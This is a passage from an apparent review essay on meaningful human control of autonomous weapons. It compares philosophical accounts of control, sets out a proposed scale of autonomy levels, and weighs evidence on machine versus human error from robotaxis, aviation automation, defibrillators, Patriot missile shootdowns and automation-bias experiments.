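The town robots fail even with an operator, because their software doesn't respond to the difference between a fighter and a civilian, or between a fighter and one who is surrendering. Tracing may also fail in a way that more supervision would not fix. The programmers might know how often the software mistakes a crutch for a rifle, but assume that the officers will allow for it. The officers might accept that they answer for the operation, but think the software is much better than it is. The necessary knowledge and sense of responsibility would then both exist, but in different people. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe such a split and conclude that there is arguably a responsibility gap, meaning a harm for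 which nobody can fairly be blamed.

Their theory therefore rejects the claim that a human must take a decision close in time to each attack. But they doubt that commanders can currently meet the tracing condition just by following official targeting procedures. They cite Dan Saxon, a former war-crimes prosecutor, on what a general would have to assess before using such a weapon, including its accuracy, whether civilians may be nearby, whether staff could switch it off immediately and whether the enemy could take over its software.

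The theory also has a consequence that is harder to accept. If the officer knows that the robots will shoot civilians, and sends them in because an empty town would be useful, the robots still count as being under meaningful human control. They do what the officer wants, and the officer understands both the weapon and who is to blame for what it does. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept this because they regard control as necessary but not sufficient for the good use of a weapon.

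### Whose reasons, and which kind?

Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, found an ambiguity in the tracking condition that applies directly to this officer's case. Motivating reasons are the beliefs and desires that move a person to act, while normative reasons are facts that count in favour of acting. If Alida takes an umbrella to work because she wrongly believes it will rain, she has a motivating reason but no normative one. Researchers who applied the theory to cars and homes had mostly told designers to track people's intentions and plans, which are close to motivating reasons.

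Veluwenkamp disagrees, arguing that meaningful human control depends on normative reasons, the good reasons people have to act, whether or not those reasons motivate them. A drug addict with an irresistible craving responds perfectly well to her motivating reasons, because she wants the drug, believes it will satisfy her and takes it. People deny that she is in control because she cannot respond to the good reasons she has to stop. The theory of guidance control therefore depends on normative reasons, and a theory of control over machines that relies on it for plausibility must depend on them too. On this reading, the ruthless officer's robots are not under meaningful human control, because the presence of civilians is a reason to hold fire whether or not the officer cares.

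The correction creates a problem for some supporters of the theory, who had used tracking to find out who is responsible. They assumed that responsibility lies with whoever has the reasons the system follows. This works for motivating reasons, which always belong to somebody, but normative reasons may not belong to anyone in particular. A classical utilitarian, for example, holds that everyone has the same reason to prevent the same suffering. If a robot responds to the reason to spare a child, we therefore can't tell from this whether the operator, the designer or the general is in charge of it.

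Veluwenkamp sees three possible responses. Defenders can deny that reasons are shared in this way, but that means rejecting many moral theories. They can return to motivating reasons, but then they need a new argument for the whole approach. Or they can assign responsibility by tracing alone, which he finds most plausible. Under this third option, the ruthless officer is answerable for the deaths even though the robots were not under meaningful human control. That seems right, but it separates responsibility from control, and campaigners wanted control partly to guarantee that somebody would be answerable.

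*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026), which extends the theory to AI agents, adds that a system can track people's immediate reasons perfectly and still fail to track their more distant ones. For example, the town robots could defeat the operation's purpose of making the town safe by obeying every instruction about where to go and when to fire.

### Different weapons, different levels of control

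In *Filling the Empty Box* (2019), Amoroso and Tamburrini take a more legal approach. They call the requirement of meaningful human control "little more than an empty box" as it stands, and give it content by identifying three functions that human control should serve. It should act as a fail-safe that keeps a malfunction from causing an attack on protected people or excessive harm to bystanders. It should promote accountability by securing the legal conditions for holding someone responsible. It should also preserve moral agency, so that a person makes the decisions that affect people's lives, bodies and property.

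They argue that no single arrangement serves these functions everywhere. The Dutch government had proposed that commanders could exercise control when they plan an operation. Amoroso and Tamburrini think this may work for a target whose location is already known, but not for a weapon that searches an area for hours while conditions change. Requiring the same close control of every weapon would go wrong in the other direction, by treating a shield against rockets like a weapon that looks for targets among civilians. They adapt a scale from the computer scientist Noel Sharkey:

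| Level | Who does what |
|---|---|
| L1 | A person selects the target and starts the attack |
| L2 | A program suggests targets and a person chooses among them |
| L3 | A program selects the target and a person must approve it |
| L4 | A program selects and attacks, and a supervisor can override it |
| L5 | A program selects and attacks with no human involvement after activation |

The default is L1 or L2. States could agree on if-then rules for exceptions, based on what the weapon is for, where it operates and how it works. Purely defensive systems such as Israel's Iron Dome might operate at L4. A weapon that targets people would need at least L3, even in a place without civilians, so that a person can check whether the target is wounded or surrendering. Learning, loitering and operating in swarms are all reasons for stricter control.

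This explains why the gun and the robots should be treated differently even though a person is on the loop in both cases. The gun can stay at L4, but in the town a soldier would have to choose each of the robots' targets.

The verdict on the gun has two difficulties. First, lower levels of human control become acceptable only once states have agreed on them, so until then ships' guns would fall under the default and a person would have to choose each incoming missile as a target. Amoroso and Tamburrini themselves doubted that the CCW would act soon, given the opposition of the United States and other military powers. Second, guns such as the Phalanx also fire at aircraft, which may have people in them. If a moral agent must take every decision that affects a life, the exception should cover missiles but not crewed aircraft.

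### Agreement on a phrase

Crootof uses three imaginary states to show how vague "meaningful human control" is. State X thinks it requires informed approval of every action a weapon takes. State Y thinks it is enough for an operator to watch and be able to veto. State Z thinks writing the program is enough. All three could sign a treaty requiring meaningful human control. State X would then have to give up the ship's gun, while Y and Z could keep it and also send the robots into the town.

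It is also unclear what humans are supposed to control. *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), notes that Article 36 wrote about control over individual attacks, but that others dropped those words. They may mean control over weapon systems, or over the functions of selecting and attacking targets. More detailed definitions help only up to a point. Crootof says of Horowitz and Scharre's components that states would argue about "informed", "sufficient" and "proper" instead of "meaningful".

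At a 2015 meeting, several states called meaningful human control too vague, subjective and unclear a concept to add anything. Crootof counters that states find it easier to agree first on a general principle, such as the right to life, and debate its content later. Vague rules may also cope better with new technology. For example, international law already forbids inherently indiscriminate weapons without listing them.

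In her own example of that rule, campaigners argued that it already made anti-personnel landmines illegal, and the United States replied that self-deactivating mines are not inherently unlawful. The vague rule gave both sides a common standard to argue about, but it didn't settle whether anyone had to remove the mines.

Crootof therefore wants to limit the vagueness with a "floor", meaning that no interpretation of the phrase may undercut the existing rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions. Her example is a commander who can attack a target with either a precision-guided munition or a bomber with a human pilot. The munition often puts fewer soldiers and civilians at risk, and she would reject any definition that gave priority to human control even when this put them in greater danger. State X's definition fails this test in the case of the gun, because waiting for approval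 could get the crew killed.

### Where the verdicts differ

All of these writers can condemn the town robots as described, and most can accept the gun. The table shows what would change each writer's verdict on the robots.

| Account | Gun against missiles | Robots in the town | What would make the robots acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 36 (2013) | Doubtful, since no person starts each burst | Fail | A person who knows why the system suggested each target and starts each attack |
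| Horowitz and Scharre | Passes | Fail | Enough knowledge of who is in the town, with suitable testing and training |
| Roff and Moyes | Passes if the whole defence is one attack | Fail | A human order and legal judgement for each attack |
| Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven | Passes, even without an operator | Fail | Reliable tracking and one informed, answerable person |
| Veluwenkamp | Passes | Fail, even if they do what the officer wants | Reliable response to the reasons that really apply |
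| Amoroso and Tamburrini | Passes once states agree on an exception | Fail | A person who chooses each target |
| Crootof | Passes | Fail under existing law | Proof that they can obey the law of armed conflict |

Suppose the software improves until the robots shoot fewer civilians than soldiers would in the same streets, and a well-trained officer understands the robots and accepts responsibility. The robots could then meet both Horowitz and Scharre's definition of meaningful control and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's. Crootof's floor would count against any definition that ruled them out. Roff and Moyes would still require a human judgement for each attack, and Amoroso and Tamburrini would still want a person to choose each target.

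Better drafting cannot remove this disagreement. Crootof's floor depends on the assumption that human control is never worth additional deaths, whereas Amoroso and Tamburrini's moral-agency function keeps a role for a person no matter how accurate the system proves to be. Delegates who agree on the words "meaningful human control" have not yet settled whether such control is ever worth additional deaths.

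### Attempts to measure control

Researchers have recently tried to turn meaningful human control into something engineers can check. *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert, 2025) sets out nine principles for autonomous systems of any kind, including tracking, tracing and backup safeguards. A design team maps everyone who can influence the system, from the user to the manufacturer and the regulator, and asks what each person or organisation knows and can do. For the town robots, this exercise should show that the required understanding is split between the programmers and the officers.

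Tracing suits this approach. Calvert and colleagues had already developed a way to score how far each person involved in automated driving can exert meaningful control. Tracking is harder to score because it depends on the AI's internal design, which Calvert leaves outside the framework. The condition that is easier to measure therefore concerns the people, but the town robots' most obvious defect is in what their software can distinguish.

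*Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) describes an experiment comparing two ways for drivers to share steering with a partially automated car. In haptic shared control, the driver and the automation act on the wheel together. In traded control, full authority passes between them, depending on whether the driver applies force to the wheel. The researchers compare behavioural measurements with questionnaire answers to see how well they agree. This matters because a feeling of control can be misleading, and even someone who only presses a button might report a strong one.

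*Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) goes as far as a single score. It rates how well a state understands its weapon (U), can predict its actions (P) and can override it (O), whether there is time to intervene (T) and whether the state can audit decisions afterwards (A). With its illustrative weights, a simple weighted sum would be:

Control = 0.25U + 0.25P + 0.30O + 0.10T + 0.10A

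The paper found no published study that measured the relative weights of these five factors. A more serious problem is that this kind of sum lets high scores on some factors make up for failure on another. If each factor runs from 0 to 1, a weapon that nobody can override could still score 0.70. Tracking and tracing, by contrast, are both necessary, so a high score on one cannot compensate for failing the other.

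*Meaningful Human Command* (2026) proposes replacing the phrase "meaningful human control" with "meaningful human command". It defines meaningful human control broadly, as a relationship in which an operator directly oversees a system and can intervene, and argues that it is paradoxical to deploy autonomous systems and then restrict their autonomy to meet that requirement. This is a good objection to definitions that require an operator to follow every move. It is much weaker against tracking and tracing, which a system can satisfy with no operator. The new term also does not resolve the hardest case, since the officer who sends the robots into the town at dusk is giving a command but still does not know whom they will shoot.

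## Do machines or people make fewer fatal mistakes?

Keeping a person in charge leads to more deaths only where the machine would have made fewer fatal mistakes than that person. Researchers can compare the two reasonably well for cars and defibrillators. For aviation, the evidence is a handful of thoroughly investigated cases, and for weapons there is almost no public evidence.

### Driving

The largest record comes from Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. Waymo says that by the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The company compares its crashes, whoever was at fault, with the number it would expect if average human drivers had covered the same distance in the same places.

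| Type of crash | Waymo | Expected from human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | about 3 | about 58 | −95% |
| Any injury | about 183 | about 1,024 | −82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | about 80 | about 437 | −82% |
| Injury crash with a pedestrian | 7 | 93 | −93% |
| Injury crash with a cyclist | 9 | 65 | −86% |
| Injury crash with a motorcyclist | 8 | 43 | −82% |

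If the first row is right, human drivers would have had about 55 more crashes with a serious injury or death, or one more for every five million miles.

The comparison depends on how Waymo calculates the "expected" column. It takes police-reported crashes involving passenger vehicles in the counties where it operates, excluding freeways, and divides them by the miles people drove there. It then gives more weight to the neighbourhoods its own cars use most. Because people fail to report about 32% of injury crashes, it raises the human figure for "any injury" accordingly. It makes no such correction for serious injuries, which probably makes human drivers look safer than they are. But Waymo counts one of its own crashes as serious only when a police report confirms it, and it cannot always get the report in time, which biases the comparison in Waymo's favour.

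*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), provides an independent check on companies' assessments of their own safety. Until June 2025, robotaxi companies had to report even trivial scrapes to the federal government, while human drivers often report them to nobody. To make the records comparable, the researchers read the reports of 977 incidents from 2021 to 2024 and counted only those for which they judged that a reasonable person would have called the police. Driverless Waymos had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, compared with roughly 900,000 for human drivers in 222 billion miles. Waymo's rate was 68% lower overall and 81% lower for crashes with injuries.

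Both analyses find that Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes than human drivers, but the size of the advantage is much less certain because they disagree on the human rate. In San Francisco, Waymo puts that rate at 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues put it at 1.27. Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area, including Oakland, and did not adjust for unreported crashes, whereas Waymo's figure gives more weight to the dense districts where its cars operate. Even compared with the lower human rate, Waymo's own rate of 0.67 is 47% lower, although it includes injuries that police never recorded.

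Part of robotaxis' safety advantage comes from empty seats rather than driving skill, because they spend much of their time with nobody inside to hurt. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) found that 28% of driverless crashes across several companies injured someone, compared with 66% of comparable human crashes. When the driverless car had people inside, the share was 44%. Jang estimates that empty seats account for about 42% of the gap in severity. Waymo replies that airbags fire whether or not anyone is aboard, and its airbag figures show much the same reduction as its injury figures. That answers the objection well for crash rates, but part of the reduction in injuries still comes from empty seats.

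The cars also seem to be involved in different kinds of crashes. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymos ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often than people did. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 Waymo crashes from August 2025 to March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. Most of Waymo's own apparent mistakes involved too much caution. One car strayed onto a freeway it was not cleared to use and stopped in the right-hand lane. A driver swerving around it hit a pickup truck, which went through a railing and fell more than 15 feet.

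These reviews rely on the companies' own accounts of crashes. Jang had a language model read such accounts and decide which vehicle struck the other. The recorded points of contact showed that the automated car had struck the other party in 26 crashes, but the model identified only seven of them. The wording of the reports apparently led it to favour the company's version, and a human reader could make the same mistake.

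### Too few deaths to count

This evidence does not settle whether Waymo's cars kill fewer people. Waymo says it has not driven enough miles to judge fatal crashes separately, so it groups them with serious-injury crashes. The IIHS study's sample included no deaths in crashes involving Waymo cars, but at the human rate, only about one would be expected in 50 million miles.

*We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026) reports two fatal crashes in Waymo's first 127 million miles, neither of them directly the company's responsibility. Matthew Raifman, a researcher at Berkeley, divided the miles by the deaths and found a worse rate than that of American drivers, who cover about 80 million miles per death. The comparison is a little unfair to robotaxis because the two rates count miles differently. When two human drivers collide and somebody dies, the national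 figure counts one death against the miles of both. When a human driver and a Waymo collide, Raifman's method counts the whole death against Waymo's miles alone. Teoh and colleagues count vehicles instead, and their data give one human-driven vehicle in a fatal crash for every 45 million miles. At that rate, 127 million miles would yield about 2.8 fatal involvements. Waymo's two would be equally unremarkable whether its fleet were as dangerous as ordinary drivers or half as dangerous.

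Phil Koopman, an emeritus professor of engineering at Carnegie Mellon, told Zipper that a clear comparison would need around two billion miles of driving. Even then, the comparison would apply only to the kinds of road in the sample. Henry Liu of the University of Michigan pointed out that Waymos had mostly driven on city streets with speed limits of 35 miles an hour or less.

The comparison also depends on which human drivers are used as the baseline. The human average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. That makes it the right baseline for estimating what happens when robotaxis replace ordinary traffic, but too easy a one for deciding whether a car should drive itself or have a sober professional at the wheel. Waymo says that nobody has the mileage data to build a stricter baseline. Its cars can also request help from remote staff in confusing situations, so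 their safety record doesn't reflect the machine alone.

### One fault in every car

Cars in a robotaxi fleet share software errors because they all run the same program, whereas a drunk driver who runs a red light doesn't make the next driver more likely to do so. In June 2026 Waymo recalled almost 4,000 robotaxis whose software could fail to recognise closed freeway ramps and construction zones. According to the regulator, all of them had the fault (ABC13 Houston, *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch*, 2026). In November the company issued two more recalls, one for cars entering closed freeway lanes and the other for cars failing to stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand. These covered its whole fleet, which Rivers puts at 4,488 vehicles (*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026).

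Faults can also affect many machines at once. Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026) describes how at least 100 driverless taxis stopped in the city's roads one evening. Some stopped on freeways, and Understanding AI reports that several crashes seem to have followed.

A shared program also has a benefit, since one repair can reach every car overnight, but the repair has to work. In November 2025, Waymo finished installing a correction meant to stop its cars from passing school buses that were letting children on or off. A year later, the US road-safety regulator opened an inquiry into that correction. The regulator found that most of the known incidents came after the installation date, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. Waymo had reported no collisions.

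Error rates are hard to compare because past miles were driven with earlier versions of the software. Koopman thinks companies should "reset the odometer" after a major update. Applied strictly, that rule would leave every version with too few miles to estimate its rate of fatal crashes. A sensible compromise is to treat the long record as evidence about the company's methods, while accepting that a good average cannot rule out a sudden failure across the whole fleet.

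### Aviation

Airliners carry a collision-avoidance system called TCAS, which exchanges signals with nearby aircraft to work out whether two of them are about to collide. If they are, it tells one crew to climb and the other to descend, and the pilots fly the manoeuvre themselves.

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev and a DHL cargo Boeing were converging at the same altitude over Überlingen in southern Germany. The Swiss controller was working two positions alone, and maintenance had disabled part of his warning equipment. He noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seven seconds later, the plane's automatic collision-avoidance system (TCAS) issued an instruction to climb, but the crew followed the controller. The Boeing's crew followed their own TCAS instruction to descend, and the two aircraft collided about half a minute later, killing all 71 people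 aboard.

The two aircraft would have missed each other if both crews had obeyed TCAS. The German investigators did not put all the blame on the Tupolev's crew, because the rules on which instruction took priority were incomplete and partly contradictory. The controller did not know what TCAS had instructed either crew to do, and TCAS did not factor in his instructions. As a precaution, international rules now require pilots to follow TCAS over a human controller when the two conflict.

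According to US Air Force figures, about three-quarters of F-16 pilot deaths happened when the aircraft flew into the ground, often because the pilot had become disoriented or had blacked out in a hard turn. Since 2014, many F-16s have carried an automatic system that compares the aircraft's path with a stored map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent and the pilot does nothing, the system rolls the aircraft upright, pulls up hard and returns control to the pilot. In 2016 it rescued a student pilot over Arizona who had lost consciousness in a steep turn. Within a decade of its introduction, the system's developers credited it with saving more than ten pilots.

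Boeing gave the 737 MAX software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the aircraft was pointing too steeply upwards. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two, and the pilots' manuals did not describe it. On a Lion Air flight in October 2018, the sensor read about 21 degrees too high. The software pushed the nose down and the captain pulled it back up more than 20 times before the aircraft hit the sea. A similar failure brought down an Ethiopian Airlines flight the following March, and the two crashes killed 346 people in total.

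The day before the Lion Air crash, another crew on the same aircraft had the same problem, cut the power to the motor that MCAS was using, and landed safely. The Ethiopian crew also cut the power, but by then their aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the trim wheel by hand. After the first crash, the US regulator had estimated that the unrepaired fault could cause as many as 15 more crashes over the life of the fleet, but it let the fleet keep flying.

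The F-16 system and MCAS both took control from a pilot based on sensor readings. Engineers gave the F-16 system three aims, in order of priority: do no harm, do not get in the pilot's way, and avoid the ground. It rarely acts unless the pilot has almost no time left to respond. MCAS could act repeatedly on a single false reading during an ordinary climb. These design differences explain the outcomes better than any general superiority of machines or people. The cases also don't provide an error rate, because there is a count of rescued pilots but no count of the near-disasters that crews prevent every day.

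### Defibrillators

An automated defibrillator checks only whether the heart is in a rhythm that a shock can end. The main one is ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart muscle quivers and pumps no blood. The other is a very fast form of ventricular tachycardia. A flat line does not qualify, because a shock cannot restart a heart with no electrical activity.

The defibrillator's pads pick up the heart's signal while everyone stands clear. The device filters out interference, then examines several seconds of the trace at a time, measuring the rate, size, regularity and shape of the waves. It compares these with limits that engineers set using recordings labelled by cardiologists. If successive stretches indicate a rhythm that a shock could treat, the device charges and advises a shock.

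The American Heart Association published performance targets for these devices in 1997. A device should detect more than 90% of clear cases of fibrillation and withhold a shock from more than 99% of normal rhythms. The second target is stricter because a shock can cause fibrillation in a healthy heart.

In real use, automated defibrillators come close to the targets or beat them. *Automated external defibrillator and operator performance in out-of-hospital cardiac arrest* (Zijlstra et al., 2017) examined 3,310 rhythm checks from 1,114 Dutch recordings. The devices detected 99% of clear fibrillation and correctly advised no shock in 98% of the rhythms that needed none. They advised a shock 1,091 times, and 44 of those were mistaken. More of these mistakes came from the way people used the device, such as moving the patient during the check, than from the device itself. In another 59 cases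 the patient never got the shock, most often because the rescuer failed to deliver it. A fully automatic model would have prevented many of those failures.

Kramer-Johansen and colleagues (2007) studied professional rescuers who used the same defibrillator either manually, reading the trace themselves, or in semi-automatic mode, where the machine judged the rhythm. In manual mode, 26% of shocks went to patients whose rhythm did not call for one, compared with 6% in semi-automatic mode. However, rescuers interrupted chest compressions for a median of 15 seconds before a shock in manual mode and 22 seconds in semi-automatic mode, and long interruptions lower the chance of survival. The researchers did not assign the modes at random, so differences between crews and patients may explain part of these results. Still, the machine's judgement was clearly more accurate. It was also slower, although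 the usual complaint about keeping a person in the loop is that the person causes delay.

This case is easy for three reasons that don't apply to weapons: the question is narrow, the device stores the trace so that cardiologists can check the answer later, and no one is trying to deceive the device.

### Arkin's case for robot soldiers

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, made the best-known argument that machines could fight more lawfully than people. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), he claims only that robots could behave better than soldiers, not that they would behave perfectly. He cites a US Army survey of troops in Iraq in which about a tenth admitted mistreating civilians, and fewer than half of the soldiers agreed that non-combatants deserved dignity and respect.

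His central point is that a robot does not need to protect itself. A soldier who sees a figure reach into a coat may shoot because waiting could be fatal. A robot can wait to see whether the figure pulls out a gun or an identity card, and if it waits too long, the army loses a machine. Robots also do not panic or take revenge for a dead friend, and they can combine data from more sensors than a person can. They also need not suffer from scenario fulfilment, in which people under stress bend new information to fit what they already believe. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people aboard, convinced that it was diving to attack, although the ship's computer had shown it climbing.

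Arkin also sketched a design for such a robot, in which software he calls an ethical governor checks each planned shot before the robot fires. The governor stores the laws of war and the mission's orders as explicit constraints, and it permits a shot only if the orders require it and no constraint forbids it.

The governor depends on descriptions that another part of the system supplies. If the system has mislabelled a farmer with a hoe as a fighter with a rifle, the attack will satisfy every constraint and the farmer will die. Arkin's robots would therefore remove the emotional causes of wrongful killing but leave misidentification as common as before or make it more common. Whether they would kill fewer civilians than soldiers do depends on how many civilians die from soldiers' fear and anger and how many from honest mistakes, and nobody has good figures for that. It also depends on how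 many die because a commander wanted them dead. A robot will not commit a massacre out of rage, but it will refuse to take part in one only if somebody has programmed it to refuse and nobody has changed the program. Arkin himself has supported a moratorium on such weapons until they can meet the standard he sets.

*The Principle of Humanity in Conflict*, a personal essay by a member of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC) and committed opponent of autonomous weapons, accepts that human soldiers misjudge figures in smoke and shadow, and that a machine might sometimes judge them as well or better. It points out that whether a machine makes fewer fatal mistakes depends on what it is compared with. A robot that recognises people carrying weapons would probably spare more bystanders than a 500-pound bomb dropped on the roof of the same building, but it might do worse than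 a robot that a soldier steers by video link, unless the link is poor. A missile that can abort when it detects people near its target seems better than one that cannot, although it is in effect deciding whether to kill. The essay also warns that overestimating a weapon's precision can lead armies to use it more.

### What is known from combat

No government is known to have published how often its autonomous weapons attack the wrong person or object in battle, and no independent body has measured it. The only available figures are scattered and concern related questions.

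The best-documented record concerns air defence. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles and shot down the two friendly aircraft mentioned earlier. In a review, the Pentagon's Defense Science Board attributed the difficulty of avoiding such errors to the volume of friendly traffic, as coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same skies. With thousands of friendly flights for every hostile missile, a system that misidentifies a tiny fraction of them can still make friendly aircraft a large share of what it shoots down. The problem is worse for a weapon that searches for a few fighters in a town full of civilians.

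Direct comparisons of people and software are rare. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that soldiers of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank about 84% of the time, while the Pentagon's Maven software did so about 60% of the time, and less than 30% in snow. Image recognition has improved a great deal since, so these numbers are a poor guide to current systems, but there are no newer public figures.

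The most quoted numbers for Ukraine come from Kateryna Bondar's 2025 report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. She wrote that software that steers a small attack drone through the last stretch of its flight, when jamming often breaks the pilot's radio link, raises the share that hit from 10–20% to around 70–80%. That is a large military gain, but in these cases a pilot has already picked the target. The hit rate measures whether the drone reached its target, not whether the target was lawful. If a drone has locked on to an ambulance, better steering does more harm by making it more likely to hit.

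How often people make fatal mistakes is no better known. United Nations monitors found that short-range drones caused 27% of civilian deaths in Ukraine in January 2025, and pilots watching live video flew most drones of this type. So having a person watch the target does not guarantee that civilians will be distinguished from combatants. But the monitors could not calculate the deaths per attack, and some of the pilots seem to have hit civilians on purpose, which would make those deaths crimes rather than errors.

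One error rate from actual use comes from Israel's software in Gaza. Officers told the magazine +972 in 2024 that Lavender, a system that marked people as suspected militants, had been wrong in about 10% of a sample of cases they checked. The Israeli military disputed the account. Lavender recommended targets to people, so the figure measures errors in the machine's advice and not how well people check such advice.

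### Why weapons resist testing

A manufacturer can test a weapon thousands of times, but the tests include only the wartime conditions that someone anticipated. Maven's trouble with snow is a mild example of this problem. Smoke, rubble, unfamiliar uniforms and damaged sensors all make what the system sees differ from the images it was trained on, and they usually occur in combinations that no test included.

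An enemy will also search for those gaps. Paul Scharre describes in *Four Battlegrounds* (2023) how a group of US Marines spent six days helping engineers train a robot to detect approaching people, and then tried to reach it undetected. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and another dressed as a fir tree. The robot detected none of them, though any human sentry would have. Fighters who discover such a trick can use it against every copy of the weapon until someone fixes the software. Worse, they can make civilians look like targets, or paint a military vehicle to look like an ambulance, which would lead the other side to distrust real ambulances.

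The biggest difficulty in comparing machines with people is that armies often never learn whether a decision was correct. A car crash leaves a wreck, witnesses and a police report, and a defibrillator stores a recording of the patient's heart rhythm. After an air strike, the attacker may have only a few seconds of video and no access to the site. If the dead man was carrying something long, the operator's belief that it was a rifle may become the official record, and engineers may later use that record to train the next version of the system. There is even less evidence when a weapon misclassifies a fighter as a civilian and doesn't fire, because nobody files a report.

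The human error rate that an autonomous weapon would have to beat is also unknown, because few strikes are investigated as closely as the one in Kabul on 29 August 2021. An American drone crew followed a white Toyota for about eight hours, and commanders concluded that the driver was preparing a bomb attack. The strike killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff called it righteous. The Pentagon admitted the mistake more than two weeks later, after New York Times reporters had visited the house, interviewed the driver's colleagues and shown that the suspicious containers in his car probably held water.

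## Does a person in the loop make the decision better?

Adding a person to an autonomous weapon's decisions makes them safer only if that person notices the machine's mistakes and can stop them in time. Most rules on autonomous weapons assume that a person adds safety, but experiments and accident inquiries show several ways this can fail. People trust the machine too much, or their attention drifts because it is nearly always right. They may also have too little time to think, or no information that would give them a reason to disagree. People also make mistakes when no autonomous weapon is involved. In Kabul, American officers watched a white Toyota for eight hours and still ordered a mistaken strike on it.

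Much of the evidence comes from systems that recommend a target and leave the decision to a person. These systems aren't strictly autonomous, but they are the best test of whether human approval improves the decision.

### Deferring to bad advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. In *We and It*, Chugunova and Sele (2020) reviewed 118 experiments on how people deal with automated systems. They concluded that people readily rely on a machine's advice, sometimes too much, but dislike giving up the final decision. Keeping a human in the loop suits both preferences, which may explain its popularity, but it doesn't correct the over-reliance. Deferring to the machine can also protect the person's reputation. In an experiment they describe, observers judged a doctor's wrong decision less harshly if the doctor had used an automated aid.

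Holbrook and colleagues studied decisions to kill in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024). In two experiments, more than 500 people played drone operators. They saw a rapid series of aerial photographs, each marked as showing enemies or civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its mark, and they had to say which it had shown. A robot agreed or disagreed, and participants could change their answer before choosing whether to fire.

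The robot's advice was random. When it contradicted participants' answers, they changed their minds 58% of the time in the first experiment and 67% in the second. Their accuracy fell from about 70% on their first answers to about 50% on their final ones, which is no better than guessing.

The participants were students and online volunteers. They could check the robot's answer only against their memory, because the photograph had disappeared. An analyst who can replay the video is in a better position. But the participants had committed to an answer before hearing the robot's. Designers often recommend this as a protection against automation bias, but it did not protect the participants here.

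Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. After a first guess, many participants received advice from a supposed human analyst or AI and could change their answer. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Automation bias was strongest among those who knew a little about AI, and it levelled off among the most knowledgeable. If knowledge causes this pattern, a short introductory course could make an officer more prone to automation bias, but the study only measured what people already knew.

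A 2025 trial by Qazi and colleagues gives some evidence on training. They recruited 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, and gave them six written cases with advice from a large language model. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three cases. These doctors scored 73% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for those who received sound advice. The trial was small and involved no patients, but the doctors knew that such models make mistakes and could ignore the advice.

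### Watching for rare failures

A person who checks a reliable machine rarely finds an error. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, volunteers searched images resembling X-rayed luggage for tools. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. Making a machine more reliable may therefore make its supervisor worse at catching the errors that remain.

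Air-defence crews face an extreme version of this problem. In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the US Army's air-defence centre, asked researchers how to keep crews vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". John Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked on the Patriot missile system since the 1970s, recounts this in *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) and considers it unreasonable to expect people to supervise a complex automated system reliably. Operators who only watch lose track of the situation, so they are slow to notice a problem and slower to take over. Over the years they also lose the skills they would need to take over.

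### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Vane asked about the two friendly aircraft that Patriot batteries shot down during the invasion of Iraq, killing three airmen. A Patriot can work in a semi-automatic mode, in which an operator must authorise each engagement, or an automatic mode, in which it fires unless an operator stops it.

The first aircraft was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. The software's criteria covered such missiles worldwide, not just those Iraq was known to have, so they were broad enough to fit an aircraft descending to land. The Patriot crew saw a symbol for a missile coming straight at them and had about a minute to decide. They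 fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed.

The Patriot crew had almost no information that could have made them doubt the symbol. The Tornado's identification transponder had probably lost power without warning the aircrew. The battery could have queried the aircraft using a second, unencrypted set of codes, but nobody had loaded them. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery's radio. The British inquiry also found that the US Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If this crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed.

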